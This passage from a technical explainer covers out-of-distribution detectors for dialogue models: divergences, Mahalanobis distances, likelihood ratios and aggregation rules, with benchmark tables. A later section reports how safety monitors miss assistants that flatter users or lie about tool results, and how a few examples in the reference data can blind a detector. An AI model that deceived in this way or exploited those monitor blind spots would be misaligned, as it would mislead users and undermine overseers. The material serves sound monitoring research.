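The factor α/(1 − α) is the same for every input and every reference, so it affects neither which reference is closest nor how the inputs rank. As α approaches 0, the order 1 − α approaches 1, where the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The ranking therefore approaches that of

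KL(q‖r) = Σ_i q(i) · log(q(i)/r(i)),

with the input first. Each word's contribution is weighted by its probability in the input, so the score is high when the input favours words that the reference makes unlikely. As α approaches 1, the score itself becomes KL(r‖q), which is high when the input lacks words that the reference favours.

Only the first of these properties looks like a sign of a dialogue shift. For example, a reference that covers three services equally might be (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01). A normal reply that deals only with a hotel might be (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and an input about gardening might be (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7).

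| Score against the reference | Hotel only | Gardening | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(input‖reference) | 0.98 | 2.62 | gardening |
| Rényi, α = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | gardening |
| Rényi, α = 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.93 | gardening |
| Rényi, α = 0.9 | 1.71 | 1.12 | hotel only |
| KL(reference‖input) | 1.95 | 1.14 | hotel only |

With α near 1, the detector would flag the hotel reply first, only because it doesn't mention taxis or trains. A larger reference set would probably contain a closer match for it, but normal replies will always leave out some of what their nearest reference contains.

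Words in the tail of the distribution can still affect the divergence. Suppose that, in response to the gardeners, the booking model keeps the same most likely words but moves a tenth of its probability to 1,000 gardening words, with 0.0001 on each. The reference gives each of those words 0.0000001, and all other words keep their relative proportions. KL(input‖reference) is then about 0.60 and KL(reference‖input) only about 0.10. No single gardening word is likely, but together they dominate KL(input‖reference), which weights each word by its probability under the input. This divergence could therefore detect the shift even when the model still offers the callers a guesthouse.

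The score can't distinguish between inputs when α is exactly 0. Darrin and colleagues describe this case as counting the non-zero entries the two distributions share. In van Erven and Harremoës's formula, the score is minus the logarithm of the total probability that the input's distribution assigns to tokens with non-zero probability in the reference. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so that total is always 1 and every input scores 0, apart from rounding error. Scores also shrink as α gets smaller, and dividing them by α keeps them on a readable scale.

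The published results fit this explanation. Averaged over the eight dialogue tests in the detailed tables of Darrin and colleagues, the AUROC is 0.66 for the KL version, 0.76 for Fisher-Rao (equivalent to α = 0.5), and 0.86 for the Rényi version. They don't give the α behind the 0.86. When a translation model received the wrong language, the Rényi version's AUROC was never more than 0.04 above the KL version's, perhaps because a change of language both adds unfamiliar words and removes familiar ones, so either direction detects it.

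This is still indirect evidence. The explanation also depends on the printed order of the arguments. If the code behind the tables puts the input first, a small α has the opposite effect. Scoring the same conversations with KL(input‖reference) would be a simple test. If the explanation is right, the result should be about as good as with a small α, and the developer would have one fewer parameter to tune. The *RAINPROOF* tables include only one version of KL, which has the reference first according to the paper's formula.

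### What the average leaves out

A bag records which words were likely at some point in the reply but not when, so shuffling the n distributions leaves it unchanged. A reply that confirms a booking and then asks for the date has the same bag as one that asks for the date and then confirms the booking, although the second might make no sense.

Comparing replies to a reference set also doesn't recover the step-by-step uncertainty that averaging removes, because two replies with the same bag get the same score against every reference.

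The detector is therefore likely to miss mismatches, where ordinary parts are combined in an odd way. The NLLB translation test with mismatched language labels supports this, since the Fisher-Rao projection reached an AUROC of only 0.54, far below plain likelihood. The model presumably still produced familiar words, so the bags looked normal. In dialogue, the detector could similarly miss a sensible sentence at the wrong point in a conversation.

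Reply length also complicates the comparison, because the formula does not correct for it. A confident three-word reply has a bag concentrated on about three tokens, while a long reply's bag spreads over dozens. The bag for a short reply such as "Yes, certainly" may therefore be far from every stored bag unless the reference set includes similarly short replies.

Better ways of summarising a reply may exist. In 2026, Hofmann and colleagues still described aggregating token-level information as a key challenge, although they worked with a model's internal vectors rather than its output probabilities.

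### Access and running costs

Darrin and colleagues call their setting black-box, but their detector needs full next-token distributions, which many commercial interfaces withhold. In LM-Polygraph, even the simpler score, which measures divergence from the uniform distribution, works only with models it classifies as white-box.

A list of the few most likely tokens would be a poor substitute because the developer would have to guess the remaining probabilities, and a small α makes the score depend heavily on how unlikely the input's words are under the reference. Setting the missing probabilities to zero would lose the detail in the tail whichever divergence is used, and it would make KL(input‖reference) infinite whenever the input contains a token that is missing from the reference. The Rényi divergence with α between 0 and 1 stays finite as long as the two bags share at least one token,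 which is a practical reason to use a small positive α instead of the KL limit.

The comparison itself takes longer than computing an uncertainty score. Darrin and colleagues measured these times per input, as part of their translation experiments:

| Score | Preparation | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | none | 0.0001 s |
| Rényi divergence from uniform | none | 0.002 s |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40 s | 0.003 s |
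| Rényi divergence from stored bags | not given | 0.09 s |

The Mahalanobis distance, which compares internal states with the centre of the normal data, also uses references but summarises them in advance. The Rényi detector goes through all its stored bags for each input, so its running time grows in proportion to their number. At 0.09 seconds, it is about 45 times slower than the divergence from uniform, but the delay would hardly be noticeable in a chat. Preparation must also take computing time, since the model has to generate a reply to every reference input, and the developer must repeat this whenever the model changes.

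Storage is manageable. A thousand bags over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens take up about 200 megabytes at four bytes per number.

The detector scores complete replies, so it can stop an unsuitable answer from being sent but can't save the computation used to generate it.

### Inspecting the matched reference

The developer can also use the search to see which stored example came closest to an input. Darrin and colleagues present this as a way to check the detector's decisions, and give examples from a Spanish-to-English model that received Catalan. The Catalan for "Last night we worked until 10 p.m." scored 1.23, and its closest reference was "Dar gato por liebre", a Spanish idiom about cheating someone. The model copied the Catalan sentence unchanged. The Catalan for "This is a very strange letter" scored 0.74, and its closest reference was "Este carro es chiquito" ("This car is tiny"). The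 model translated part of it, as "This is a molt estranya card".

They think the model generally performs better on inputs that are close to the reference set and whose match has a similar meaning. However, a strange letter and a tiny car share little except the sentence pattern, and in the appendix they describe the resemblance as grammatical. A low score is also not a reliable sign of a good answer. Across the OOD inputs in their main translation results, the Rényi score had a correlation of −0.65 with BERTScore, so inputs further from the references tended to have worse translations. But for shifts of subject within the same language, such as medical or parliamentary text, the correlation was 0.10.

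None of the published examples involve dialogue, but a developer of a booking system could still learn from the matches, for instance, that an unsupported request for meal vouchers came closest to an ordinary restaurant booking. With a small α, the score is also nearly proportional to KL(input‖reference), which is a sum over tokens, so the developer can list the words that contributed most. In the gardening example, "tomato" adds 2.97 and the other three words together subtract 0.36.

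## Distances between internal representations

The booking model's word predictions for the garden call, and so its bag of distributions, may look fairly ordinary. A developer who runs the model can also read its hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes for every token before making a prediction. The detectors below mostly compare a new input's hidden states with those of normal conversations.

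### From token vectors to a distance

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, worked out such a detector for summarisers and translators. These models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. For an input of L tokens, the encoder's last layer produces the vectors h_1 to h_L, and the detector averages them:

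z = (1/L) Σ_i h_i.

It does this for every example in the reference set, then computes the mean μ of the averaged vectors and their covariance matrix C, which records how much they vary in each direction. Together, μ and C define a Gaussian, a single bell-shaped cloud of points. The anomaly score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the cloud:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ).

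Strictly, this is the squared distance, but taking the square root would not change the ranking.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and normal conversations have a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. An input 10 units from the centre along the first coordinate scores 100/100 = 1, which is unremarkable, while an input 5 units away along the second scores 25/1 = 25. Straight-line distance would rank the first input as farther from the centre. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compares straight-line and Mahalanobis distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, and Mahalanobis distance separates the groups far better.

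MD(z) equals −2 log p(z) plus a constant, where p is the density of the fitted Gaussian. The score therefore estimates how rare an input is among normal data, and it is only as accurate as the Gaussian's fit. Fitting C also takes a lot of data. With 1,024 coordinates, C has 524,800 separate entries, and it has no inverse if there are 1,024 or fewer reference examples.

Ren and colleagues also compute a version of the score for outputs, using the decoder's vectors for the generated text. They fit the Gaussian for this version to human-written outputs, so the score measures how far the model's text is from human-written text.

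Darrin and colleagues use the score 1/(1 + MD), which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. A high score means the input is normal, whereas under their general rule for anomaly scores a high score means it is anomalous. They describe the vector as the output of an encoder's last layer, but their dialogue tests use DialoGPT, which has no encoder, so it is unclear which vector they used there.

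### When normal data form several clusters

A single Gaussian has only one centre, which can fall where there are few or no normal conversations. Suppose a booking model places hotel conversations around (−5, 0) and train conversations around (5, 0), and each group has a variance of 1 in both directions. If the groups are equally common, the overall mean is (0, 0), and the variance is 26 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. A hotel conversation at the centre of its group then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25/26, or 0.96, from the overall mean. A call about gardening that lands at (0, 0), far from both groups, has a distance of 0 and is therefore rated as more normal than the hotel conversation.

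Darrin and colleagues argue that text generators break the single-cluster assumption. As evidence, they give two plots of the hidden states of translation encoders, reduced to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They present the plots, in which the points form several clusters, as a failure case for the Mahalanobis distance.

The plots make the problem plausible for dialogue, where a booking model also handles several quite different tasks. But they come from translation models and don't show how often shifted inputs fall between clusters. The Mahalanobis distance was also the best of the older scores in the same paper's dialogue tests.

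A test with the multilingual model BLOOMZ gives some further support. Darrin and colleagues asked it to translate sentences from languages in its training data, mixed with German sentences, which they treated as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.71 for the Rényi divergence from the closest stored bag. Each familiar language probably forms its own cluster, which would hurt a detector with one centre. But the two detectors use different parts of the model, so clustering may not fully explain the gap.

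If the reference examples have labels, the developer can fit a centre for each class. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this for a guardrail, a model that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. It averages each prompt's token vectors from the second-to-last layer, then computes one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. It scores a new prompt by the smaller of its Mahalanobis distances to the two means, using the same covariance matrix for both classes. In the booking example, separate centres for hotels and trains would give the typical hotel conversation a score of 0 and the garden call a score of 25. Conversations about both a hotel and a train might still fall between the centres.

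### Subtracting the distance to general text

Some inputs are unusual in any setting. A hotel request full of typing errors may lie far from other bookings, but it also lies far from most other text. Ren and colleagues correct for this with a background reference, a second Gaussian with mean μ_0 and covariance C_0 that they fit to a broad sample of general text. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

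RMD(z) = MD(z; μ, C) − MD(z; μ_0, C_0).

Suppose the misspelt hotel request has a distance of 60 from normal bookings and 55 from general text, while the garden call has distances of 50 and 20. The hotel request is more unusual by plain distance. Subtracting the distance from general text gives relative distances of 5 for the hotel request and 30 for the garden call, so the garden call now ranks as more unusual.

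Ren and colleagues treat a negative score as a sign that the input is relatively in-distribution and a positive score as a sign that it is OOD. Zero is only a rough boundary because the formula leaves out a constant that depends on the overall spread of the two Gaussians. Bookings vary less than general text, so an input that scores exactly zero will usually still be more probable under the booking Gaussian. A developer should therefore set the threshold from the scores of real normal conversations.

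For the output version, the background Gaussian is fitted to the model's own outputs on general text, so no human-written answers are needed. The background therefore also includes the kinds of mistakes the model makes on unfamiliar input.

The main experiment, from 2022, used the summarisation model PEGASUS, fine-tuned on BBC news articles from the XSum dataset. The researchers fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 XSum examples to represent normal inputs, and a background Gaussian to 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of English web text. The out-of-distribution inputs included casual chats from the dialogue dataset SAMSum and news articles from CNN/DailyMail. The researchers measured detection by AUROC.

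| Score | SAMSum chats (far shift) | CNN/DailyMail (near shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.851 | 0.424 |
| Input Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.651 |
| Input relative Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.828 |
| Output Mahalanobis | 0.985 | 0.944 |
| Output relative Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.958 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN/DailyMail, so the summariser was generally more confident about these articles than about BBC articles like those it was trained on. This may be partly because the model often wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of summarising CNN articles, and a stock sentence like that can have a high probability at every step. The sentence is also very different from a real summary, which may be why the output distance did so much better than the input distance on this shift.

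The SAMSum figures are weaker evidence than they seem that a method can detect a shift from one kind of dialogue to another, because they come from giving chats to a news summariser. Chats differ from news in format, register and subject all at once, whereas small talk sent to a booking model is still dialogue.

Ren and colleagues also used the background data in a simpler way, training a logistic regression classifier to tell the vectors of XSum articles from those of C4 documents. The input version reached 0.997 on CNN/DailyMail. However, its scores for near and far shifts largely overlapped, whereas the relative distance placed other news between BBC articles and chats. That ordering helps a developer who wants to answer mildly unusual inputs and refuse very unusual ones.

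The subtraction can make detection worse when a shifted input is also far from the background. An input with a distance of 70 from normal data and 75 from general text gets a relative score of −5, lower than the misspelt hotel request. This may have happened when Ren and colleagues tested an English-to-French translation model on legal texts. The plain input distance was already close to chance, at 0.511, and the relative distance fell to 0.389. They note that the legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which could explain why every method did poorly. That overlap doesn't explain why the subtraction made the result worse, but a large distance between legal language and the background would.

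The background data for a dialogue system should include conversation. Web pages contain few transcripts of phone calls, so a background built only from them could understate the distance of inputs that a booking service wants to catch. The choice of background may matter less than this suggests, since web text worked well for the SAMSum chats and the translation results hardly changed when Ren and colleagues replaced one web collection with another.

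### Comparing a tuned model with its base model

A developer who has tuned a language model already has a background reference, namely the base model from before tuning. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score an input x by the likelihood ratio

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x),

where each p(x) is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens of x. A high ratio marks an OOD input. The developer needs token probabilities for the input from both models, but no hidden states and no stored examples, because the normal data have already shaped the tuned model.

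The idea comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics. If the distribution of shifted inputs were known, the best possible test would divide an input's probability under that distribution by its probability under the normal one. The base model replaces the unknown distribution, assuming that shifted inputs are still ordinary human language.

Dividing the base model's probability by the tuned model's also removes much of the effect of length. Suppose a short remark about tomatoes has a log-probability of −40 under the base model and −50 under the tuned one, while a long hotel request has −160 and −120. Under the tuned model alone, the hotel request looks far stranger. The log ratios are 10 and −40, which correctly rank the tomato remark as stranger. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the normal data were long newsgroup posts and the OOD data were short snippets of film reviews. Raw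 likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of normal and OOD inputs in the wrong order, while the ratio reached 1.000 with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters.

They also tested three collections of user requests to assistants, including CLINC150. The table gives the AUROCs for the same Llama model, alongside those of an older Mahalanobis detector that is given the intent of every reference example.

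| Requests | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Mahalanobis with intent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The labels helped most on CLINC150, which has 150 intents, compared with 13 in ROSTD and 5 in the version of SNIPS used here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the large number of intents explains the difference. This would fit the earlier point about clusters, since a detector with intent labels doesn't have to treat 150 kinds of request as a single cluster.

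The ratio is less reliable when the base model also handles the shifted input badly. In a test on text messages, Zhang and colleagues tuned the model on legitimate messages only and treated spam as OOD. Raw likelihood scored 0.960 and the ratio 0.866. With a larger Llama model, the gap was wider, at 0.957 and 0.810. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters. The base model presumably also gives these misspellings a low probability, so dividing by it cancels much of the evidence. On the Enron email collection, however, the ratio scored 0.991 and raw likelihood 0.721.

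The same problem could affect a booking service that receives garbled text or a phone transcript full of transcription codes. Small talk should be easier to detect, because a base model trained on conversation gives it a fairly high probability.

Short questions are also difficult. Zhang and colleagues took a Llama model tuned on mathematics and tried to separate maths problems from general yes-or-no questions. The ratio for the question had an AUROC of 0.13, so they had the tuned model answer each question and computed ratios for the answer too. The ratio for the answer by itself reached 0.61, and the ratio for the answer given the question reached 0.75. For a model tuned on law, the answer by itself scored 0.89 and the answer given the question scored 0.13. Zhang and colleagues favour the answer by itself, which stayed above chance throughout, but a developer can't tell which version works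 best for a particular model without some shifted examples.

If the developer's tuning trained the model to predict only the agent's replies, the model hasn't learned from it what customers' messages normally look like, so its probabilities for those messages may not reliably indicate which ones are out-of-distribution.

### What averaging hides

Both Mahalanobis scores first average the token vectors, which can erase an anomaly. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In a normal sequence, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In an OOD sequence, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No OOD token is near a normal one, but both kinds of sequence average to about (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance can't separate them.

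The same effect could occur on a larger scale in a conversation. If one sentence in a long hotel booking asks for something quite different, its tokens are only a small share of those averaged.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. For a learned vector w and token vectors z_1 to z_L, the weight of token s is

a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_r exp(β w·z_r),

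where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point in the same direction as w. The pooled vector is Σ_s a_s z_s.

Take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a normal sequence, w·z is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018. The pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96), and its product with w is 1.93. In an OOD sequence, w·z is 0 for both tokens. Both get a weight of 0.5, and the product is 0. The two kinds of sequence are now easy to tell apart. (For their own run of this toy example, Hofmann and colleagues based the weights on distance from w, which works better in two dimensions.)

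The full detector uses M such vectors, w_1 to w_M. For each one it also pools all the tokens of the normal training data into a prototype μ_j, and the anomaly score is, up to a constant,

d² = Σ_j (w_j·z̄_j − w_j·μ_j)²,

where z̄_j is the input's pooled vector for w_j. If β is 0, every token has the same weight. With as many vectors as coordinates, the score then reduces to the Mahalanobis distance, so AP-OOD is a generalisation of the older method.

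Training adjusts the vectors to make d² small on normal examples. A second term in the objective, −Σ_j log ‖w_j‖², keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. The language model stays unchanged, and the method can use OOD examples but doesn't require them.

In 2026, Hofmann and colleagues repeated the XSum experiment with PEGASUS and obtained these AUROCs.

| Score | SAMSum chats | CNN/DailyMail |
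|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.779 | 0.417 |
| Entropy | 0.871 | 0.598 |
| Input Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.690 |
| Input AP-OOD | 0.998 | 0.975 |

AP-OOD had no room to improve on the Mahalanobis distance for the SAMSum chats, but it did improve on it for the near shift to CNN/DailyMail articles. At a threshold that accepts 95% of BBC articles, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 92% of the CNN/DailyMail articles and AP-OOD accepted 13%. The near-shift result is more relevant here because a change from one kind of dialogue to another is closer to a near shift, although these articles are still news.

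The output scores changed more between the two papers. For CNN/DailyMail, the output Mahalanobis distance was 0.944 in the 2022 paper and 0.627 in the later one. The choice of reference may explain the difference. Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to human-written summaries, while the AP-OOD procedure takes its reference vectors from the decoder's output. A reference built from the model's own summaries would include the model's usual faults, so similar faults on shifted articles would stand out less.

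AP-OOD helped less in translation. Its average AUROC over eight shifts was 0.748 for input vectors, against 0.710 for the Mahalanobis distance, and perplexity reached 0.723 without any references. Hofmann and colleagues explain that perplexity did well because a source sentence has few correct translations, so a spread-out prediction suggests that something is wrong. In summarisation, a spread-out prediction is normal because an article has many good summaries. On this account, dialogue should be more like summarisation.

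Perplexity's detection performance also varied a great deal between models. On computer-related texts, its AUROC was 0.343 in Ren and colleagues' experiment and 0.913 in the later one, even though both groups trained the same type of translation model on the same English-French data.

### Tests on decoder-only chat models

Current chat models are decoder-only, meaning one network both reads the conversation and writes the reply. They have no separate encoder output to average, so the developer has to choose a layer and which tokens to use. Hofmann and colleagues tried AP-OOD on a decoder-only model, Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards. Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, searched the layers of Llama and Qwen models for those most strongly associated with a chosen subject. The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal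 examples without needing them to form a Gaussian cloud.

The most detailed test on chat conversations is MOOD, a benchmark that Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then tested whether adding an OOD score to the guard's score would catch the missing kinds. They measured Mahalanobis distance in the guard model's last hidden layer, with safe conversations as the reference set. For perplexity, they tuned a separate model to predict whole safe conversations, including the user's messages.

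The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that each combination caught with Gemma 2 9B while flagging 1% of normal safe ones. The average covers the seven kinds of unsafe conversation left out of training and one familiar set. Each monitor caught about 91% of the familiar set. For the seven left-out kinds alone, adding the Mahalanobis distance raises the average from 31.3% to 38.1%. The last column shows the share of harmless conversations that each monitor flagged after they were machine-translated into Swahili.

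| Monitor | Average of eight unsafe test sets | Jailbreaks | Extreme flattery | Harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 58.6% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 64.7% | 53.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 59.9% | 97.8% |

The results in the Swahili column are a problem for a safety monitor, but they show that the Mahalanobis distance detected a change of language almost perfectly.

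Averaging was a problem here too. Perplexity worked well on flattery, where many of the words are unusual. It failed when an assistant lied about the result of a software tool, because only a few tokens were unusual and they barely changed the average over the whole conversation. The Mahalanobis distance did little better, raising the share caught from 0.6% to 2.7% in one of the two test sets of such lies.

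Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the average share of unsafe conversations caught stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can be enough because of their effect on the covariance matrix. If k of the n reference conversations belong to a distinct group, the squared distance from μ to the centre of that group cannot exceed (n − k)/k. With 40,000 conversations and a group of 20, the squared distance is at most 1,999. The distance is therefore at most about 45, which is below the range of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues give as typical.

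This makes harmless false alarms easy to fix, but it also means a few unwanted conversations can spoil the reference set. If a company fits the Gaussian to its own chat logs and 20 of the 40,000 conversations are small talk, the detector may treat small talk as normal.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) found with decoder-only models of 360 million to 4 billion parameters that the Mahalanobis distance can even rank inputs backwards. Saghir treated toxic messages as OOD, described each input by nine numbers that summarise how its representation changes from layer to layer, and used them to measure its distance from normal examples. On new examples matched for length, the AUROC was 0.457 for ToxicChat, a set of conversations between users and AI systems, and 0.444 for a set of hateful tweets. The ToxicChat figure is compatible with chance, but the AUROC was also clearly below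 0.5 for toxic web comments and ironic tweets.

The nine numbers did contain useful information, since a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.656 and 0.644 with them. The distance failed because the toxic messages resembled one another. For any group of inputs G with centre ν and covariance C_G, the average squared distance from the normal centre is

(ν − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(C⁻¹ C_G),

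where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term depends on how far away the group's centre is, and the second on how spread out the group is. For the hateful tweets, the centre was further away than that of the normal tweets, which added 0.38, but the tighter spread took away 2.08. A booking service could run into the same problem if it received a stream of nearly identical automated messages.

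Differences in text length can make a detector look better than it is. One hidden-state score that Saghir tested had an AUROC of 0.919 for spam, but only 0.530 when the comparison used texts of similar length. Telephone transcripts and hotel bookings may also differ in length, so a dialogue test that doesn't control for length could partly be measuring it.

The rankings were not backward in every comparison. Saghir's distance performed clearly above chance in five of ten further comparisons, and the other five were inconclusive. Two of the better results came from changes of topic, with AUROCs of 0.79 for encyclopaedia entries and 0.69 for news.

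## Combining many references into one score

A detector with 1,000 stored conversations computes 1,000 divergences for every new input and must combine them into one score to compare with its threshold. In the dialogue tests by Darrin and colleagues, the rule for combining the divergences mattered about as much as the choice of divergence.

Let D_1 to D_m be the divergences between an input and the m stored references. Minimum aggregation takes the smallest, so a single close match makes an input look normal. Mean aggregation takes the average, (1/m) Σ_j D_j, so every reference counts equally. The k-th nearest neighbour rule takes the k-th smallest divergence, which is the minimum when k is 1. A developer can also fit one summary to the references in advance and measure the input's distance from it. The Mahalanobis distance works this way, with a centre and a covariance matrix as the summary.

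### Two stored replies and three inputs

This example reuses the vocabulary "hotel", "taxi", "train" and "tomato", with two bags in the reference set. One favours "hotel", (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the other favours "taxi", (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The table shows the scores of three inputs under the Rényi divergence at α = 0.5. The fitted summary in the last column is the average of the two bags, (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1).

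| Input | Minimum | Mean | Second nearest | Distance from the average bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Hotel and taxi, (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Tomato, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The hotel reply exactly copies a stored reference, so its minimum is 0. Its mean is 0.32, because the taxi reference contributes half of the average. The reply that mixes the two services has a mean of only 0.15. Averaging therefore ranks a reply from the reference set as stranger than a blend that isn't in the set. The second-nearest rule does even worse, giving the hotel reply the same score as the tomato reply, because only one reference resembles the hotel reply.

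The blend's low score may be harmless, because real customers do book a hotel and a taxi together. The copy's high score matters more, and it rises when that kind of conversation is rare among the references. Suppose nine of ten references favour "hotel" and one favours "taxi". A taxi reply identical to the stored one then has a mean of 0.57, while a reply split between "hotel" and "tomato", (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), has a mean of 0.19. The mean would therefore flag the ordinary taxi booking before the reply that is partly about tomatoes. The minimum is 0 for the taxi reply and 0.15 for the split one.

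### When Rényi and Fisher-Rao stop agreeing

With minimum aggregation, the Rényi divergence at α = 0.5 and the Fisher-Rao distance rank inputs in the same order, because both depend only on the largest overlap Σ_i √(r_j(i)·q(i)) between the input's bag q and any stored bag r_j. The two measures also agree under the k-th nearest neighbour rule, where both depend only on the k-th largest overlap.

The mean can rank inputs differently under the two measures, because it depends on all the overlaps and the measures space them differently. For example, the hotel and hotel-and-taxi replies have mean Rényi divergences of 0.32 and 0.15 but mean Fisher-Rao distances of 0.240 and 0.241, so the order reverses, though only slightly. Fisher-Rao distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. With two references, an input's mean distance therefore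 can't be less than half the distance between them, and each stored reply has exactly that mean distance.

Adding a third reference removes this protection. If the developer adds one that favours "train", each stored reply has a mean Fisher-Rao distance of 0.32, but the three-way blend (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) has a lower mean of 0.28.

### The mean as a summary in disguise

For some measures, averaging over all references gives exactly the same ranking as a fitted summary. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, reference first,

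(1/m) Σ_j KL(r_j‖q) = KL(r̄‖q) + c,

where r̄ is the average of the stored bags and c does not depend on the input. A developer who uses this rule could delete all the stored bags except their average without changing the order of any two inputs.

The same thing happens with internal vectors. If C is the covariance matrix of the reference vectors z_j and d is the number of coordinates, then

(1/m) Σ_j (z − z_j)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − z_j) = MD(z) + d.

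Averaging the squared distances to every reference therefore ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance to the centre does. The garden call that lands between the hotel and train clusters again looks more normal than the calls in either cluster.

The Rényi divergence with a small α behaves much like KL(q‖r), with the input first. Averaging it over the references also amounts to comparing the input with a single summary, this time the geometric mean of the stored bags, rescaled to sum to one. A geometric mean is very low for any word that is very unlikely in most references. Suppose "platform" has a probability of 0.1 in one train booking and 0.0000001 in nine other references. Its ordinary average is 0.01, but its geometric mean is about 0.0000004. A common railway word therefore counts as nearly as foreign to the booking service as a gardening word. Minimum aggregation avoids this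 because the input can still match the train booking on its own.

### Minimum against mean on dialogue

Darrin and colleagues ran both rules against their MultiWOZ references. These are the AUROCs for the Rényi version with a tuned α.

| Shifted conversations | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog (everyday conversation) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| DailyDialog Act (everyday conversation) | 0.91 | 0.60 |
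| MELD (conversations among several people) | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| IEMOCAP (scripted and improvised scenes) | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| MRDA (meetings) | 0.87 | 0.66 |

The minimum performed best on every corpus, usually by more than 0.2. When set to catch 95% of the Switchboard conversations, the detector also wrongly flagged 44% of normal conversations with the minimum and 82% with the mean.

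DailyDialog is the exception, with a gap of only 0.07. DailyDialog Act comes from the same collection, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.72 and 0.91. The two versions may divide the conversations differently, which would change how much text the model sees and how it replies.

The size of the gap also depends on the divergence:

| Divergence | MELD, minimum / mean | DailyDialog Act, minimum / mean | Switchboard, minimum / mean |
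|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, tuned α | 0.85 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| Fisher-Rao | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.80 / 0.59 |
| KL | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.67 |

With KL, the minimum is only 0.02 or 0.03 better than the mean. The high scores require both the minimum and the tuned Rényi divergence, and replacing the minimum with the mean or Rényi with KL loses most of the benefit. Tuning α may have favoured the minimum, but the mean is weak with all three divergences and never exceeds 0.67 in these tables.

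The geometric-mean argument probably explains this, though Darrin and colleagues don't test it. A small α makes the score sensitive to words in the input that are very unlikely under a reference. That helps if the detector can pick the reference that shares the input's subject, because the words that are still unlikely are then the unfamiliar ones. Averaging over all the references removes this benefit, because ordinary hotel words also raise the score when they are compared with train bookings. KL with the reference first mainly penalises words that are likely under the reference but missing from the input. Even the closest reference usually has some of these, so choosing it helps little.

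If this is right, the gap should shrink when the references and the normal test conversations all come from a single service, such as hotel bookings. Testing this would only require selecting different conversations from MultiWOZ.

### Close languages reverse the result

The mean did better in some of the translation tests, where the shifted input was in a language closely related to the one the model was built for. The AUROCs again use the Rényi version with a tuned α.

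| Model's language and shifted language | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Catalan | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Dutch, Afrikaans | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Spanish, Portuguese | 0.78 | 0.84 |

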